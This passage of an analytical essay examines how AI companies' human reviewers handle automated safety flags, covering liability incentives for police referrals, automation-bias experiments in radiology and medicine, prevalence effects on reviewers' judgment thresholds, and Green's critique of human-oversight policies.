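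Liability affects a company's thresholds differently at different steps. Once an employee has read an account, a decision not to refer it leaves a record that plaintiffs can use if the user later kills someone. A mistaken referral usually causes the company much less trouble, because the person may never learn who contacted the police. Like a bail judge, the employee risks more by missing a dangerous person than by acting against a harmless one, and so has a reason to refer people on weaker evidence than the public interest would justify.

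At the earlier step, a company has an incentive to raise the software's cut-off so that fewer accounts reach a reviewer and it knows less about the users it misses. Its published figures might even improve, because reviewers would see only the most alarming accounts and refer a larger share of them. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, and its commitment to reassess its automated thresholds makes a secret increase riskier, but its published figures would not reveal one.

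Companies can also act without having an employee judge the user. In its October post, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when someone keeps fixating on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so a historian will get the same limited answer as someone who wants to copy an attack. OpenAI presents the automatic endings as a way to intervene earlier, and a wrongly ended chat does far less harm than a police visit.

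Privacy law gives companies some reason not to report. Jeong explains that under South Korean law, a company that voluntarily gives a user's conversations to investigators risks a privacy claim and may have to defend itself by showing an urgent danger to life or physical safety. If it stays silent, it risks a negligence claim. Jeong advises companies to decide in advance who makes the decision and by what criteria, and to keep a tamper-proof record of the reasoning. Such a record would protect an investigator whose advice managers rejected, so managers have a reason to be wary of keeping one.

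According to Bond, Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues that companies should not have this discretion because the only people who examine their safety systems are those who profit from them. Marple wants independent regulation, including a duty to report violent threats. British Columbia's lawsuit could have a similar effect. The province wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI handles conversations that might lead to violence, so if it wins, a judge will help decide when OpenAI must call the police.

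## Experiments on reviewers who work with automated flags

At OpenAI, software flags an account, reviewers read it, and other staff decide whether to call the police. The record of a case can't show how much the flag influenced these people, because they also read the conversation and knew how each kind of mistake might hurt them. In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which flags are wrong and how many cases are real, then see how people respond.

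### Radiologists and false alarms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for breast images. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system, though no such system existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

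A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, is closer to the work of reviewing flags. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the blood vessels. The last two columns of the table show how often readers correctly called those scans unremarkable.

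| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless brain scans cleared, no AI | Harmless brain scans cleared, false AI flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare good advice with bad advice, so part of the gap may come from good suggestions helping readers. The brain-scan figures compare a false flag with no flag, so they measure only the harm. Inexperienced readers correctly cleared the scan in 19 of 30 readings without a flag, but in only 7 of 30 with a false one. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way, but 30 readings are too few to show that false flags don't affect them. In the mammogram study, readers who were also classed as very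 experienced did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, partly because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. The tool's apparent reliability also matters. After the trust-building round, 70% of its suggestions were right, so the radiologists had some reason to rely on them. Staff who check Meta's automatic removals, which have a precision of 80–90%, could come to trust them in a similar way, but flags at cut-off A on the invented AI service could not earn that trust, because 400 in every 401 are false.

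### Doctors checking a language model

A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors would catch a chatbot's mistakes. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

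Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that the errors affected three of the six cases, and that the group exposed to them averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. This 11.6-point difference is an average over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 23 points on the other three.

The course did not prevent this, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot eliminate automation bias. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done even worse. Like the mammogram study, the trial had no comparison group without access to AI, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with a fallible chatbot than they would have done without one.

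### Advice that fits a prior belief

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias among members of the Dutch public and found none. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people).

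The Dutch experiments do not contradict the radiology results. They tested whether people defer more to a machine than to a person, so someone who deferred to both equally would show no bias on that test. Participants also had the conflicting evidence in front of them, while a radiologist has to find it in the image.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. It would explain how a tool can add to discrimination even when staff often override it, since they may do so only for some people. Some of Virginia's judges showed such a pattern when they were lenient towards high-scoring white defendants.

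A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but also no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused many families of childcare-benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Officials may instead be less prone to selective adherence than the public even without a scandal, and a single survey taken so soon after one can't show which explanation is right.

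### Rare targets and widening categories

Reviewers must also decide how much evidence they need before they call a case harmful. Psychologists separate this from the ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. If $H$ is the share of real targets a person identifies, $F$ is the share of other items they wrongly call targets, and $z$ converts a share into its position on a normal curve, then

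$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}.$$

The first number, $d'$, measures the person's ability. The second, $c$, is the criterion, and a higher value means the person needs more evidence. A change in $c$ means the person's threshold has drifted.

When targets are rare, people searching for them tend to miss a larger share because they raise their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target. In one experiment, volunteers looked for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays, and missed a considerably larger share when the proportion of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while the ability to tell targets from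 other items hardly changed. In many of these tasks, people miss about 10% of targets when targets are common and 30% or 40% when they are rare.

The true effect is probably somewhat smaller. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis. Still, reviewers who see few real cases are likely to miss a larger share of them.

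In the first study in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 Harvard students judged 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. For half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. For the other students, the share stayed at 50% and their judgments did not change.

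The effect persisted even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common. In another version, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and they began to call neutral faces threatening as threatening faces became rarer.

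In the last experiment, which most resembles a policy team's work, 84 students played members of an ethics board and read 240 short research proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Similarly, a moderator who sees fewer vicious comments might start removing rude ones, even though the written policy has not changed.

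### Why the two effects pull in opposite directions

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) proposed an explanation based on what people can observe about their own work. For example, a reviewer might catch 84% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 16% of harmless ones.

| Per 100 cases | 50 harmful | 10 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Times the reviewer says "harmful" | 50 | 23 |
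| Harmful cases missed | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless cases condemned | 8 | 14 |

Without feedback, the reviewer notices only that they now rarely answer "harmful". That could mean there is less harm or that the reviewer has become too lenient, and a reviewer who suspects leniency will start to answer "harmful" more often. With feedback after every case, the reviewer learns that nearly all their mistakes are now false positives, so they will answer "harmful" less often.

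Lyu and her co-authors had 51 people judge whether dots were blue, both with and without feedback, while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they didn't. In an earlier pilot, the shift was 1.2 standard deviations with feedback and 0.6 without it. People who had the feedback first also stayed cautious about calling dots blue for a while after it stopped.

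When targets become rarer, reviewers may miss more of them or widen their definition of a target, but the widening is less reliable in realistic tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal if they received feedback, and did not change significantly if they didn't. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found only a weak, statistically insignificant widening without feedback.

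The professionals who judged blood cells without earlier feedback were cautious from the start, perhaps because they were used to seeing few abnormal ones. Earlier studies found that people who know a target is rare miss more of them even if nobody corrects their answers. Reviewers are therefore most likely to widen what they count as harmful when they get no feedback, don't know how common the harm is and apply a vague definition. They are most likely to miss real cases when they get feedback or already know that such cases are rare.

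### What each shift would cost

Suppose reviewers with a $d'$ of 2 check every flag at cut-off A on the invented service, where 95 flagged items are harmful and about 38,000 are harmless. The last two columns show the weighted total of their errors, with each wrongly upheld flag counted as 1 and each miss as either 100 or 999.

| Criterion $c$ | Harmful cases upheld | Harmless cases upheld | Total cost, miss = 100 | Total cost, miss = 999 |
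|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, more evidence needed | 66 | 2,500 | 5,500 | 32,000 |
| 0 | 80 | 6,000 | 7,500 | 21,000 |
| −0.5, less evidence needed | 89 | 11,700 | 12,400 | 18,000 |

A reviewer who becomes more reluctant to uphold flags because real cases are rare is right to do so if a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongly upheld flag, but not if it is 999 times as bad. So this tendency could improve the review of spam and harm the review of weapons questions. A manager who tells reviewers only to be accurate will push them towards the top row of the table, because wrongly upheld flags make up most of their mistakes at every criterion listed.

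Changing the classifier's cut-off may also change the reviewers' criterion. If the operator lowers the cut-off from B to A, the share of flags that are real falls from about 1 in 64 to 1 in 401. Reviewers who notice may demand more evidence, which would undo some of the gain in recall. Nobody has tested this with misuse classifiers, and most of the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues collected used targets in 2–5% of trials, so 1 in 401 is well below the usual range.

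### How much a review queue resembles the laboratory

In these experiments, somebody knows the right answer to each case. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study in which security professionals missed rare fake IDs, points out that real screening cannot supply feedback on every decision. If someone already knew whether each ID was genuine, nobody would need the screener. The same applies to people who review flagged chats. Some laboratory answers are also uncertain. The three specialists who labelled the blood cell images agreed on 547 of the 748.

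The laboratory results suggest that reviewers who get no regular feedback would widen the category they are judging, or at least change it little. But reviewers at cut-off A would soon learn that almost every flag is false, and knowing this makes them more likely to miss real cases. The second effect is probably stronger in such a queue, because the evidence for it is more consistent. Alert fatigue in hospitals also makes staff more likely to miss real problems.

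Widening definitions are a more serious concern with the people who label Meta's prevalence samples, because they judge ordinary content, in which violations are very rare, against loosely defined categories such as bullying. If bullying declined while the labellers gradually broadened their idea of it, measured prevalence would stay flat and hide the improvement. Meta could check for this by slipping the same borderline posts into its samples every few months and comparing the labels.

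Reviewers working through a real queue get some feedback, but it is selective. Appeals reveal false positives, and a news story may reveal a miss. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on breast-cancer screening in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer, even though it was rare. By analogy, reviewers will probably uphold more flags if their managers circulate every embarrassing miss, and fewer if they hear only from angry users. The same imbalance leads a manager to choose a self-protective cut-off, but here it affects each reviewer's judgment.

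Operators can also give reviewers feedback by adding test cases with known answers. In earlier search experiments, a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, made people more willing to report targets even after they became rare again. A weekly accuracy report might not have the same effect, because in Caruso and colleagues' analysis, feedback given only after a block of trials made no reliable difference. All of the evidence for that finding came from one publication.

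The experiments also differ from real review work in duration and stakes. The blood-cell task took about an hour, and a student judging dots had only a small bonus at stake. A reviewer who checks 200 flags in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, repeats this the next day, and may have to answer for a decision months later. The experiments are good evidence that these tendencies exist and of what can reverse them, but their percentages are not a sound basis for forecasting how many harmful chats a safety team will miss.

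### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Experiments like these matter for policy because governments often treat human review as a safeguard. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies of this kind and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green thinks the evidence shows that people mostly can't. Green argues that requiring oversight then makes matters worse, because it lets an agency justify adopting a flawed tool by saying someone will check it, and lets the agency and the vendor escape responsibility when the tool does harm.

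The mammogram study shows how a radiologist could be blamed for the software's error. Inexperienced radiologists gave the wrong rating about 80% of the time when the software's suggestion was wrong. In a real hospital, each of those ratings would carry a radiologist's name, so an investigator could fault the radiologist for not looking properly, and the hospital could keep the software.

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Green's concern extends to online platforms, where he says human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

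The best evidence that people can oversee an algorithm under some conditions comes from Allegheny County, where screeners often rejected wrong scores that a database fault had produced. Without the screeners, nobody would have caught those scores. They had independent information about each family, whereas the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly analysed. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias.

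This reply does not refute Green's proposal that agencies should justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of human oversight works, and win public approval before they adopt the tool. Allegheny County could offer such evidence. An AI company that gives reviewers two minutes to judge a flagged message with a score would need evidence from its own review queue, because neither the screeners nor the radiologists worked under those conditions.

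Making reviewers accountable also solves only part of the problem. If a company disciplines them for missed violations but not for wrongly upheld flags, they may rely less on the classifier but, to protect themselves, still uphold nearly everything it flags. Even careful reviewers see only the cases in the queue, so someone who can examine the rest of the traffic has to be responsible for what the classifier never flags.
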